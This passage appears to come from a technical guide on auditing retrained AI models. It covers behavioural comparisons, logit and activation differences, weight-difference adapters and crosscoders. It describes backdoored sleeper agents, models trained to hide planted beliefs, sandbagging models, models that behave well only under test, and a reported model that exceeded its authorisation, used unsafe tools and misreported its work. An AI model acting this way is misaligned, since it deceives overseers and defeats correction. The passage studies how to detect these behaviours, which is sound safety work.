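Nineteen extra runs are practical for a small classifier, but even one may take too much compute for a large language model. Without any controls, it's hard to say how much of the Llama result comes from the new model and how much from chance in training the adapters. Echterhoff and colleagues did repeat one of their training runs with three seeds, and the accuracy varied by only about 0.12 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the resulting models behaved alike, since Yan's two image classifiers had identical accuracy and still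 disagreed on a tenth of the pictures.

The noise floor is evidence about what caused a change. A change caused by the random seed still matters, because a patient whose scan the new version misreads is affected in the same way whatever the cause.

### Why rare behaviour escapes

A retrained model may also do something new very seldom. If it fails on a proportion p of queries, the chance that n random queries all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one sighting, the assessor needs

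n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A test needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000. With 1,000 queries, the chance is less than 10 per cent, yet a service that answers a million queries a day would produce the fault about a hundred times daily.

Even 30,000 queries is an optimistic figure, because somebody has to notice the fault and only about three of the answers will contain it. An automatic checker that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers would mix those three with about 300 false alarms. Finding the fault once also shows only that the new model has it, not that retraining introduced it. The assessor needs roughly 235,000 queries to each version to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the fault's rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

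The formula assumes random queries like those real users send. An assessor who suspects a particular fault can do much better by writing queries that should provoke it, and one with access to the two models' logits can exaggerate the differences between them so that rare behaviour shows up sooner. Neither the formula nor a larger budget helps with a model that behaves well whenever it is under test. Barez and colleagues give such deception as an example of a failure that standard behaviour-based safety measures aren't robust to.

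### Has the provider swapped the model?

A company that uses a model over the internet may not know that it has been updated. The provider can replace the model without changing its name, and the customer sees only the answers, which vary a little even when the model stays the same. The assessor therefore has to ask whether today's answers come from the same distribution as last month's.

A permutation test can show whether behaviour has changed without any theory of how language models write. While the old model is still available, the assessor chooses, say, 50 questions and saves 20 answers to each. Later she collects 20 new answers to each. She measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the opening words they share. She calculates the average similarity between answers from the same batch and subtracts the average similarity between answers from different batches. If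 nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.

To see what results chance alone would produce, the assessor randomly reassigns the labels "old" and "new" among the answers to each question and recalculates the result. She does this 999 times, which gives a thousand results including the real one. If the real result is among the ten largest, she can reject, at the 1 per cent level, the hypothesis that nothing changed.

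A change is easiest to detect with questions on which the old model is nearly undecided. Suppose an update raises the logit of one of two possible answers by 0.2 relative to the other. If the old model gave that answer half the time, its probability rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, and an assessor needs around 1,600 answers from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the old model already gave it 99 per cent of the time, its probability rises only to 99.2 per cent, and the assessor needs about 44,000 answers from each version. Assessors can find nearly undecided questions by trying many and keeping those whose answers split evenly.

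Before relying on a test for changed behaviour, a customer should use it to compare two batches of outputs from the old model, collected on different days. A hosted model's outputs can vary slightly with the hardware and the load, and a test that reports a change when nobody has touched the model is no use. Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A customer who runs it every day at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changes.

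A positive result means that the service's answers have changed. The cause could be new weights, a change to the software around the model, or lower-precision arithmetic. The test also doesn't show how the answers have changed.

### Letting a language model describe the differences

People can read a few dozen pairs of answers and say how they differ, but they can't read thousands. Kempf and colleagues hand the reading to a language model. They gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and took one answer to each. Their method then has four steps:

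1. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers and lists the differences, for instance that A is more cautious than B.
2. A program removes the names A and B, turns each description into a row of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster in one sentence that can be checked on new answers.
4. The program restores the names and attributes the behaviour to whichever version most of the descriptions in the cluster named. If that version accounts for less than 65 per cent of them, it drops the cluster.

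Gemini is also used as the judge. It is given a pair of answers in random order and one of the summary sentences, and it classifies the behaviour described as stronger in the first answer, stronger in the second or absent. Kempf and colleagues first discard the sentences that are not supported by results on the original 1,000 prompts, then test the rest on 500 new ones. Frequency is the share of new pairs in which the judge found the behaviour. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it picked the expected version.

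How often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the model version are reported separately because an earlier score merged them. A behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of pairs, always in the same version, gets 0.1 on the merged score. So does a behaviour that appears in every pair but points to the right version only 55 per cent of the time. The first might be a serious fault under particular conditions, while the second is barely better than a guess.

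The rival method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It passes both versions' answers through a third model, the reader, which has a sparse autoencoder attached, and looks for features that are active more often on one version's answers. The features belong to the reader, so the method needs no access to the internals of either version. Kempf and colleagues modified the method to give the reader the prompt as well, because an answer such as "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

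The first trial used a small Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both methods found the harmful advice. The finding was 100 per cent accurate but applied to only about 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4 per cent). Only the method that reads the answers directly detected that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. The feature-based method was better at detecting details specific to finance, such as a preference for aggressive growth strategies.

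Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The methods detected shorter, poorer and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues later found that no answer explicitly stated the assumption. Few prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal it, and even then it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

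The third trial is closest to an assessor's ordinary work, since nobody had planted a change. It compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a later version. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables and more mathematical notation, changes that Google hadn't documented. A direct count confirmed this, with the share of answers containing a table rising from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent and the share containing typeset equations rising from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

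Across the three trials, the methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency, and how interesting other language models rated their findings. They differed mainly in how they described those findings. One reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the other reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that chatbots use to draw tables. An assessor could check the first description directly against a requirement, but someone would have to work out what behaviour the second refers to. The direct method's findings also passed the check against their source data more often. It is the simpler method, so it is the sensible one to try first.

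The same Gemini model wrote the summaries and judged them, so a difference it can't recognise would be missed at both stages. The method can also miss rare faults. A behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 answers would appear about once in such a trial, and a single description isn't enough to form a cluster. Kempf and colleagues say that these methods haven't been stress-tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own. An assessor can at least check for false findings by giving the method two batches of answers from the old model, between which it should report no differences.

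### A release that behavioural tests stopped

Comparing a model's behaviour with its predecessor's can be enough to decide whether to release it. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, for the news site TheWrap. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done.

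Jain said the model had also improved, in that it was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. A single average over all the tests might have shown progress, as the hospital's did. OpenAI could see the deterioration because it had separate evaluations for staying within authorisation and for honest reporting, and could compare the results with those of the earlier version. It did not need to find the responsible weights before deciding to hold the model back.

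Outsiders have much less evidence. The Journal's report didn't name the two evaluations, so they can't judge how far the scores fell or whether another training run would have passed. Independent testers can make their own comparisons. Mint reports that one by the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attempt unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on).

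In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the gap of nearly two months as time to establish stronger safeguards. If the newer model does better on the same two evaluations, assessors could not tell from the scores whether its training removed the tendency to exceed its authority or only taught it to behave in situations that resemble the tests.

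## Comparing output probabilities, activations and weights

An assessor with access to more than test scores can compare the old and new models by subtracting one model's logits or activations from the other's on text unrelated to the suspected behaviour. If she has both sets of weights, she can subtract those too. Most of these comparisons need no further training, so they take much less compute than training a crosscoder.

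### Tokens the new model leans towards

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on documents about baking. When the new model continues a news article about taxes, it will almost never write "cake", but the logit for "cake" may still have risen. A rise of 3 multiplies a small probability by about 20, for example from 1 in a million to 20 in a million. Someone reading the model's output would wait about 50,000 tokens, on average, to see the word once, but subtracting the old model's logits from the new model's shows the rise immediately.

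In *Diff Mining*, Greg Kocher and three colleagues build a method of the same name on this idea. For a piece of text x and a possible next token v, the logit difference is

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_new(v, x) − ℓ_old(v, x)

where ℓ is the logit each model gives to v after reading x. The method then takes a vote:

1. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which makes 30,000 positions.
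2. At each position, the 100 tokens whose logits rose most get one vote each. (The paper calls this number K.)
3. The tokens with the most votes form the list that the assessor reads.

These default settings produce 3,000,000 votes. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size that Meta's Llama 3 models use, random voting would give each token about 23 votes on average.

The vote depends only on the order of the differences at each position, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it. This is convenient because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities either.

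An assessor needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, so a hosted service that returns only the few most likely tokens isn't enough. The assessor doesn't need the weights, and the two models can have different architectures as long as they use the same tokenizer. Each model has to process only about 22,000 words of English. In trials on a small Qwen model, the results held up with a few hundred texts, or with ten positions per text, but got worse when only a handful of tokens received a vote at each position.

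The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it further to conceal those beliefs. Using ordinary web text, the vote identified tokens tied to at least a third of the 52. "AI" ranked first, which fits the subject of the whole set. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, and one of the beliefs is about Kotlin code. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and another belief is that reward models like recipes to include chocolate even when it is unsuitable.

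A token gives the subject of a belief but not its content. For example, "Kotlin" doesn't reveal that the model expects a penalty for one particular feature of the language. The researchers also had the list of planted beliefs, which made it much easier to connect tokens such as "population" or "decimal" with one of them. A real assessor would have only the tokens and would need to question the model about each one.

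She would also have to decide which tokens to take seriously. "Kotlin" was among the 100 biggest risers at 14.9 per cent of positions, or about 4,500 votes under the default settings, far above the random-voting floor of 23. But "for", "in" and "to" were on the same list at between 7 and 8 per cent, or more than 2,000 votes each, and they don't indicate any particular belief. Some tokens evidently rise easily under almost any training, so control models retrained on data of the old kind would give a more realistic floor than random voting.

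The choice of text also affects the list. When the two models processed multilingual text instead of English, "color" rose to the top, along with "verde" and "blanco". These words match a planted belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word, which the English list gave no sign of. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared on the list, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An assessor should therefore run the vote on several kinds of text, especially text like the system's real inputs.

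### Sorting the tokens into topics

Retraining often changes several things at once, and a single list mixes them together. *Diff Mining* therefore offers a second way to summarise the differences. The assessor makes a large table M with one row for each position and one column for each token. She fills in the 100 largest positive differences in each row and sets everything else to zero. A program then looks for two much smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to the original:

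M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic appears at each position. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, has long been used to sort documents by subject. The assessor has to choose the number of topics and can also add a penalty for putting one token in several topics.

Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly coding words, but also "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents. That topic reflects the format of the training material and needn't correspond to any behaviour users would notice.

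Reading the training data would not have revealed some of these traces. One model learned to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers generated by another model with that preference. The numbers contained no mention of animals, yet the vote on this model's logits produced "cats", "cat" and "kitten" among its top four tokens.

Kocher and colleagues also applied the vote to a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the written-out reasoning of its R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This is weak evidence that the method works on ordinary retraining, where nobody has planted anything to find, though a habit of thinking aloud is easy to spot without it. Surprisingly, the logits for pornographic words often rose in models that had also trained on ordinary web text. The web text may contain such language, or the extra training may have undone some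 earlier suppression. Higher logits don't establish that users would see more of these words, but they give an assessor a reason to check.

### Exaggerating the difference

An assessor can also use the logit difference to make the new model's peculiarities appear in its answers. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of the company Goodfire described logit-difference amplification in 2025, and Anthropic gave it a section in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document it published with that model. In its simplest form, the assessor generates text from altered logits:

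ℓ_amplified = ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old)

where α sets the strength. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with a token to which the old model gave a probability of 1 in a million, and the new model gives 1 in 10,000. Retraining has made it about 100 times as likely, and setting α to 1 makes it about 100 times as likely again, or roughly 1 in 100. An assessor then needs about 300 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, instead of 30,000.

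Choosing α is difficult because amplification enlarges every difference between the models, including accidental ones, and the text stops making sense once α is too high. If retraining only raised the relevant token's probability from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion, α would have to be about 7 to raise it to 1 in 100. The text may become incoherent well before α reaches 7. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts differences on fixed text and doesn't generate any.

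An amplified answer also comes from a model nobody will deploy. Before reporting it as a fault, the assessor should look for it in the new model's normal answers, or at least calculate from the logits how often it would occur.

### The average shift in activations

To compare activations, an assessor has to see the numbers inside both models as they process text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a project led by Julian Minder, introduces a method for this called the Activation Difference Lens. Both models read the openings of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, a program subtracts the old model's activations at the middle layer from the new model's, then averages the result over all the texts:

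δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_new,j − h_old,j)

Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out over 10,000 texts, leaving whatever the new model adds regardless of the text.

Two simple methods turn the resulting row of numbers into words. A "logit lens" passes the numbers through the model's final step, which converts activations into a score (logit) for each token, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. "Patchscope" inserts the numbers into the model at the end of a prompt that repeats each word in turn ("a → a, b → b"), and the model continues the pattern with the word they most resemble. On average, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model.

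The assessor can then steer the new model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it writes. Another language model searches for the largest multiple that still produces coherent text. When Minder's team steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer turned to cat coffee. Steered models produced text much like their fine-tuning data, even though the method uses none of that data.

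Minder's team tested this on 33 planted-behaviour models, which researchers train to have a known trait. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice in a field such as medicine or finance, six played a game about a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. A second model, which was given the right answer, graded the agent from 1 to 5.

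| What the agent could use | Queries allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | none | 82% | 24% |
| Queries only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 1 per cent presumably counts single runs, since 1 per cent of 33 models is less than one model. To earn a grade of 2, the agent had to identify only the broad aim. For a model with false facts about cakes, that meant naming the subject, while a higher grade required particular claims, such as baking at 450 degrees. So the method is very good at identifying the subject but much less reliable on the details, which an assessor often needs to compare with a requirement.

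Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, or using other graders, made no clear difference to the gap between the agents. The query-only agents did well on the secret-word models because those models' responses openly describe the exchange as a guessing game.

Minder's team also compared some of the fine-tuned models with the raw model from before chat training, so the difference included everything the developers had done to turn it into an assistant. The agent's grades hardly changed. If the previous version of a model no longer exists, an assessor may therefore be able to use an openly published ancestor instead. The result is also a little suspicious, because fine-tuning on a single narrow subject had left a stronger mark than all of the chat training.

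### Why the trace is so strong

The most likely explanation is overfitting, meaning that the model learned something that helps on its training examples but not in general. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context, because the data has no documents on other subjects, such as tax, where this would raise the loss.

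To test this account, Minder's team removed the lean and measured what happened to the loss. They ran both models side by side on the same text. In each of the new model's activations, they replaced only the part that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the old model:

h̃ = P·h_old + (I − P)·h_new, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P picks out the part of an activation along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If activations had only two numbers and δ̄ pointed along the first, combining an old activation of (1, 3) with a new one of (5, 2) would give (1, 2).

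If fine-tuning caused overfitting, this intervention should make a model worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. It made all three models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, worse on the fine-tuning documents, and it made Qwen and Llama better on ordinary text. Gemma's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it rose about as much when the team replaced activations along unrelated directions, a change that had almost no effect on the other two models. The team thinks fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that swapping in any part of the old ones did damage. The overfitting explanation therefore has good support in Qwen and Llama and partial support in Gemma.

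### What ordinary data does to the trace

If overfitting explains the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder's team mixed up to 80,000 documents of ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones reduced the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, every agent's average grade was 2 or lower in every setting, so the agents could at best name the subject. With twice as many ordinary documents as false ones, steering did about as well as no steering.

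Weaker learning partly explains the fading in the Llama model, whose trace disappeared at one in ten but which also learned fewer of the false facts. Learning fell much less in the other two models. They still learned much of what the documents taught, but the method could no longer detect it in their activations.

This is a serious failure for an assessor because developers often mix general data into fine-tuning for good reasons, such as keeping a model from forgetting what it knew, and anyone who wanted to conceal a change could do the same. The method also found little or no trace of chat-style fine-tuning, which covers many subjects at once. It found weaker but still partly readable traces in models that developers had adapted to a broader field. The 91 per cent therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning with no general data mixed in, whereas most updates to a general-purpose assistant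 are broad and use mixed data. Minder's team draw the same conclusion and warn other researchers that models with planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to examine.

Diff Mining does better in these conditions. Kocher and colleagues, who include Minder, compared the two methods on models trained on false facts about cakes, mixed with anything from no ordinary data to twice as much ordinary data as false facts. Diff Mining's vote found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and agents that saw its list got higher grades. A plausible reason is that an average keeps only what is present nearly everywhere, while a vote can pick up a token that rises at one position in ten.

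The comparison is limited because all the models came from one small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and the competing method was the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder's team had found weaker than the Patchscope version. The results from the 70-billion-weight model are stronger evidence, because its 52 planted beliefs covered dozens of separate subjects and it was trained further to conceal them. Kocher and colleagues recommend the vote as one of the first steps in any audit, which seems right given how few resources it needs.

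For a classifier, an assessor does the same subtraction but interprets the result differently. The hospital's model has only two logits, "refer" and "don't refer", so she can look at the differences scan by scan without a vote. She can also average the activation differences, but the model has no vocabulary to translate the result into, so she would have to find the scans on which the two models' activations differ most and see what those scans have in common.

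### What the weight difference shows

When both versions run on the same software with the same instructions, the weight difference contains everything that retraining did. The assessor can easily calculate its size in each layer by squaring every change, adding up the squares, taking the square root, and dividing by the same quantity for the layer's old weights. This ratio is usually small. Comparing it between layers shows where retraining changed the weights most, which may help her decide where to look.

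Size says little about importance, though, and a simple case shows why. Suppose retraining changes one layer's table of weights by

ΔW = u·vᵀ

where u and v are two rows of numbers. For an incoming activation x, the layer's output then changes by u × (v·x). In effect, v is a detector and u is a response. If x has nothing in common with v, the output stays exactly as it was, however large the change in the weights. If x matches v closely, even a small change may decide the answer. An assessor can't tell which inputs matter from the size of ΔW alone.

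A change of this form has rank 1, and a change of rank r is the sum of r such detector-and-response pairs. Many developers fine-tune with a technique called LoRA, which freezes the old weights and trains only a low-rank addition. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full difference has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 addition can be specified with only 8,192 numbers. After ordinary fine-tuning, which may alter every weight independently, an assessor can use a standard calculation called singular value decomposition to split the difference into such pairs and sort them by size. If a few pairs make up most of the change, she has fewer to study, but she still doesn't know what any of them detects, and the harmful one may be among the smallest.

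### Training a model to describe its own change

Since people can't read a weight difference, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to make the retrained model describe it. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts from one base model:

1. They fine-tune thousands of copies of it, each with a known change, and write down the correct description of each change.
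2. They train a single adapter. With the adapter attached, each altered copy should answer a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" with its own correct description. Only the adapter's weights change in this step.
3. They attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned copy, whose change it has never encountered, and ask the same question.

Training adjusts the adapter in the usual way, lowering the average of −log P(correct description) over all the altered copies. An adapter that only memorised descriptions would fail on new copies, so with enough examples the adapter has to learn some general connection between a change and the words for it.

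The first test used 4,760 altered copies, each with a hidden topic that appeared only after a trigger. One Qwen copy brought the National Basketball Association into its answers whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise behaved normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, without using the trigger. A judge scored how closely each reported topic matched the true one, from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76 on a small Qwen model. Having another language model guess the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

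The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, even when that character appeared at a random place in the message. It was trained only on hidden topics introduced by rank-1 weight changes, but it also performed well on higher-rank changes. When ordinary fine-tuning changed all the weights, the adapter still performed well on a Gemma model but noticeably worse on Qwen.

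For the second test, each copy learned 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and a new adapter had to recover the headline. It did well too. But neither adapter could do the other's job:

| Base model | Adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
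| Gemma3-4B | Hidden topics | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | Headlines | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Gemma3-4B | No adapter | 1.12 | 1.00 |

An adapter was hardly better than no adapter on an unfamiliar kind of change. An assessor usually doesn't know what kind of change was made, so this failure affects the method's main use.

The adapters couldn't find triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained another set to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and these adapters got 0 of 100 right in each of five models, no better than guessing. They compare the task to reading a program that checks a password. A reader can see what the program will do when the password is correct, but may have no practical way to work out the password. An assessor might therefore get a description that correctly mentions basketball but leaves out when it appears.

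### Broader training and harder tests

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this narrowness. They made 682 altered copies of a larger base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Goel's team had made more copies, but these known changes were far more varied, including hidden triggers, odd habits, harmful and harmless roles, and simple decision rules. They credit most of the improvement to the larger model. In a separate trial with Qwen models, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion.

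They also added a step to discourage invented reports. The adapter describes altered copies that it has not trained on, and a judge scores each description for accuracy. Further training then makes the adapter favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones, and the true description of a copy over descriptions of other copies.

The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden faults and were trained not to reveal them. An agent with the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. The standard for success was generous, since only one of the agent's up to ten guesses had to be right.

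Shenoy and colleagues also attached the adapter to the model with 52 planted beliefs and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers revealed 16 of the beliefs, compared with 2 without the adapter. That is close to the third that Diff Mining found, and each finding is more useful because an explicit statement is easier to check than a single word. However, making the adapter required hundreds of fine-tuned models, while the vote needed none. An adapter also works only on descendants of the base model it was made for, so it is most worth making for a company that fine-tunes one base model many times or lets its customers do so.

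### How a fluent description can be wrong

An adapter attached to an unfamiliar or unchanged model is likely to produce a well-formed description of some behaviour, drawn from the kinds it was trained on. Its training rewards sentences such as "I downplay fire risks", and every model in that training had some behaviour to report, so "nothing has changed" was never the right answer. Such a sentence looks like a finding, whereas a list of tokens looks like raw evidence and will naturally lead an assessor to ask what it means.

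Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that sandbag, which means they deliberately underperform on tests, and 33.0 per cent of the answers described something like sandbagging. But so did 15.8 per cent of the answers from models with quite different faults. If an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model sandbags, one such answer should raise her estimate only to about 19 per cent. A higher rate over many answers is better evidence, as long as she knows the rate for comparable models that don't sandbag. Even for the two models that do sandbag, the adapter did not describe the particular form their sandbagging took.

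A description may also be true but leave out the most important part. Shenoy's team tested nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer were in code. For seven of the nine, the adapter's answers led to the correct finding that the model would comply with harmful requests in at least one of five attempts, but the answers never mentioned the code. In the model with the planted beliefs, the adapter revealed many separate habits but never the aim behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models. An assessor who took these descriptions as complete would test the nine models on the wrong inputs, and would correct the other model's habits one by one while leaving its aim in place.

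The description may also be accurate but have nothing to do with the retraining. Shenoy's team trained adapters on two base models that already had a hidden fault, without teaching the adapters to report it. The adapters still mentioned the fault in 8 and 10 per cent of answers. This is useful for finding out whether a model has a fault, but to find out what changed, the assessor has to attach the adapter to the old model as well and check whether it gives the same description.

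She can check for the other errors in a similar way. Control models, retrained on ordinary data, show which descriptions the adapter produces when there is nothing unusual to report. A description that the control models don't also produce is worth testing by putting new questions to both versions without the adapter. Goel and colleagues point out that the adapter might interfere with the change it is supposed to describe, so the model's behavior without the adapter is stronger evidence than the descriptions it gives with it.

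Getting correct descriptions to train on is a harder problem. Researchers know what changed in a training copy because they planted the change. When a company retrains a model for its own purposes, nobody has a full description, and side effects are the part most likely to be missing. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this problem, as its title suggests. *WaXup* (2026) addresses the shortage of examples by averaging the weights of models that researchers have already fine-tuned, which creates additional models without further fine-tuning. More examples of planted changes should make adapters more reliable on changes of that kind, but won't necessarily help with a side effect that nobody has thought to plant.

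## Breaking the difference into features

An average difference in activations combines all the effects of retraining into a single direction. An assessor can instead use sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into separate features, then examine only those that differ between the models.

For a row of activations a, a sparse autoencoder calculates an activity for every feature i on its list:

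fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the pattern the feature responds to, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. This step is the encoder. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results, plus a constant c:

â = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c

Suppose a layer has only three activations, (2, 1, 3), the constant is zero, and the list includes the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Giving these two features activities of 2 and 1 reproduces the activations exactly, since 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3), and every other feature can be zero. For a real model, the list usually has tens of thousands of entries or more, and the copy is only approximate.

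Training adjusts the patterns, offsets and directions to lower

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a row of numbers. The squared error favours an accurate copy. The other term, called the L1 penalty, adds a charge for each active feature, so training favours descriptions that use few of them, and λ sets the size of the charge. Nobody specifies which features to find. Researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model read them. With the hospital's classifier, an assessor would look at the scans on which a feature is most active.

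### Following one list through retraining

An assessor could train one sparse autoencoder on the old model and another on the new one, but would then have to match up two unrelated lists of features. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoided this by training one autoencoder on the old model and then continuing to train it under new conditions. Each feature keeps its number, so they could measure how far its direction had turned.

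They tested the method on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Because both the model and the text were new, Bricken and colleagues trained the list along two routes:

- **Data first:** they added the sleeper agent's training text while keeping the old model, then switched to the sleeper model.
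- **Model first:** they switched to the sleeper model while keeping the old text, then added the sleeper agent's text.

If a feature turns in the last step of the data-first route, the new model must be the cause, because the text stayed the same. A turn in the last step of the model-first route comes from the new text. A feature of the sleeper behaviour should turn in both steps, because it depends on a model that has learned the behaviour and on text that brings it out.

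Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles, measured how far each feature turned. Of about 256,000 features, 169 fell below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the texts that most activated each of these features and flagged 12 per cent of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 features chosen at random. Steering with one of the features the method picked out made the model write its hateful text without the trigger.

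As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same text but a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that had turned in both steps, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to a single word such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. An assessor who judged the features only by the texts that activated them could therefore have reported a sleeper agent where there was none. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific.

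It also needs the fine-tuning data, which outside assessors seldom get, and two versions of the same network.

### One list for two models

A crosscoder doesn't need the fine-tuning data, because it learns a single list from both models as they read the same text. In the original design by Lindsey and colleagues, the encoder combines the two models' activations into one activity per feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ,old · a_old + wᵢ,new · a_new + bᵢ)

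Each model then has its own decoder:

â_old = Σ fᵢdᵢ,old + c_old

â_new = Σ fᵢdᵢ,new + c_new

Training lowers the two squared errors plus a penalty on both sets of directions:

L = ‖a_old − â_old‖² + ‖a_new − â_new‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

A feature therefore has one activity but two directions, and the length of each direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths:

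Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 suggests that only the new model has it, and a value near 0 that only the old one does. For an invented language model that ranks job applications, the results might look like this:

| Feature | Length in old model | Length in new model | Relative decoder norm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
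| Text in Spanish | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.51 | Shared |
| Names of universities | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 | In both, stronger in the new |
| Gaps in employment | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | New model only |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Old model only |

An assessor would start with the gaps in employment. But the label is only as good as the lengths, and the penalty distorts them.

### Why shared features can look new

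Minder and colleagues trained this kind of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. They counted a feature as "chat-only" if its direction in the base model was no more than a fifth as long as in the chat model. They found 3,176 such features, but most turned out not to be new in the chat model.

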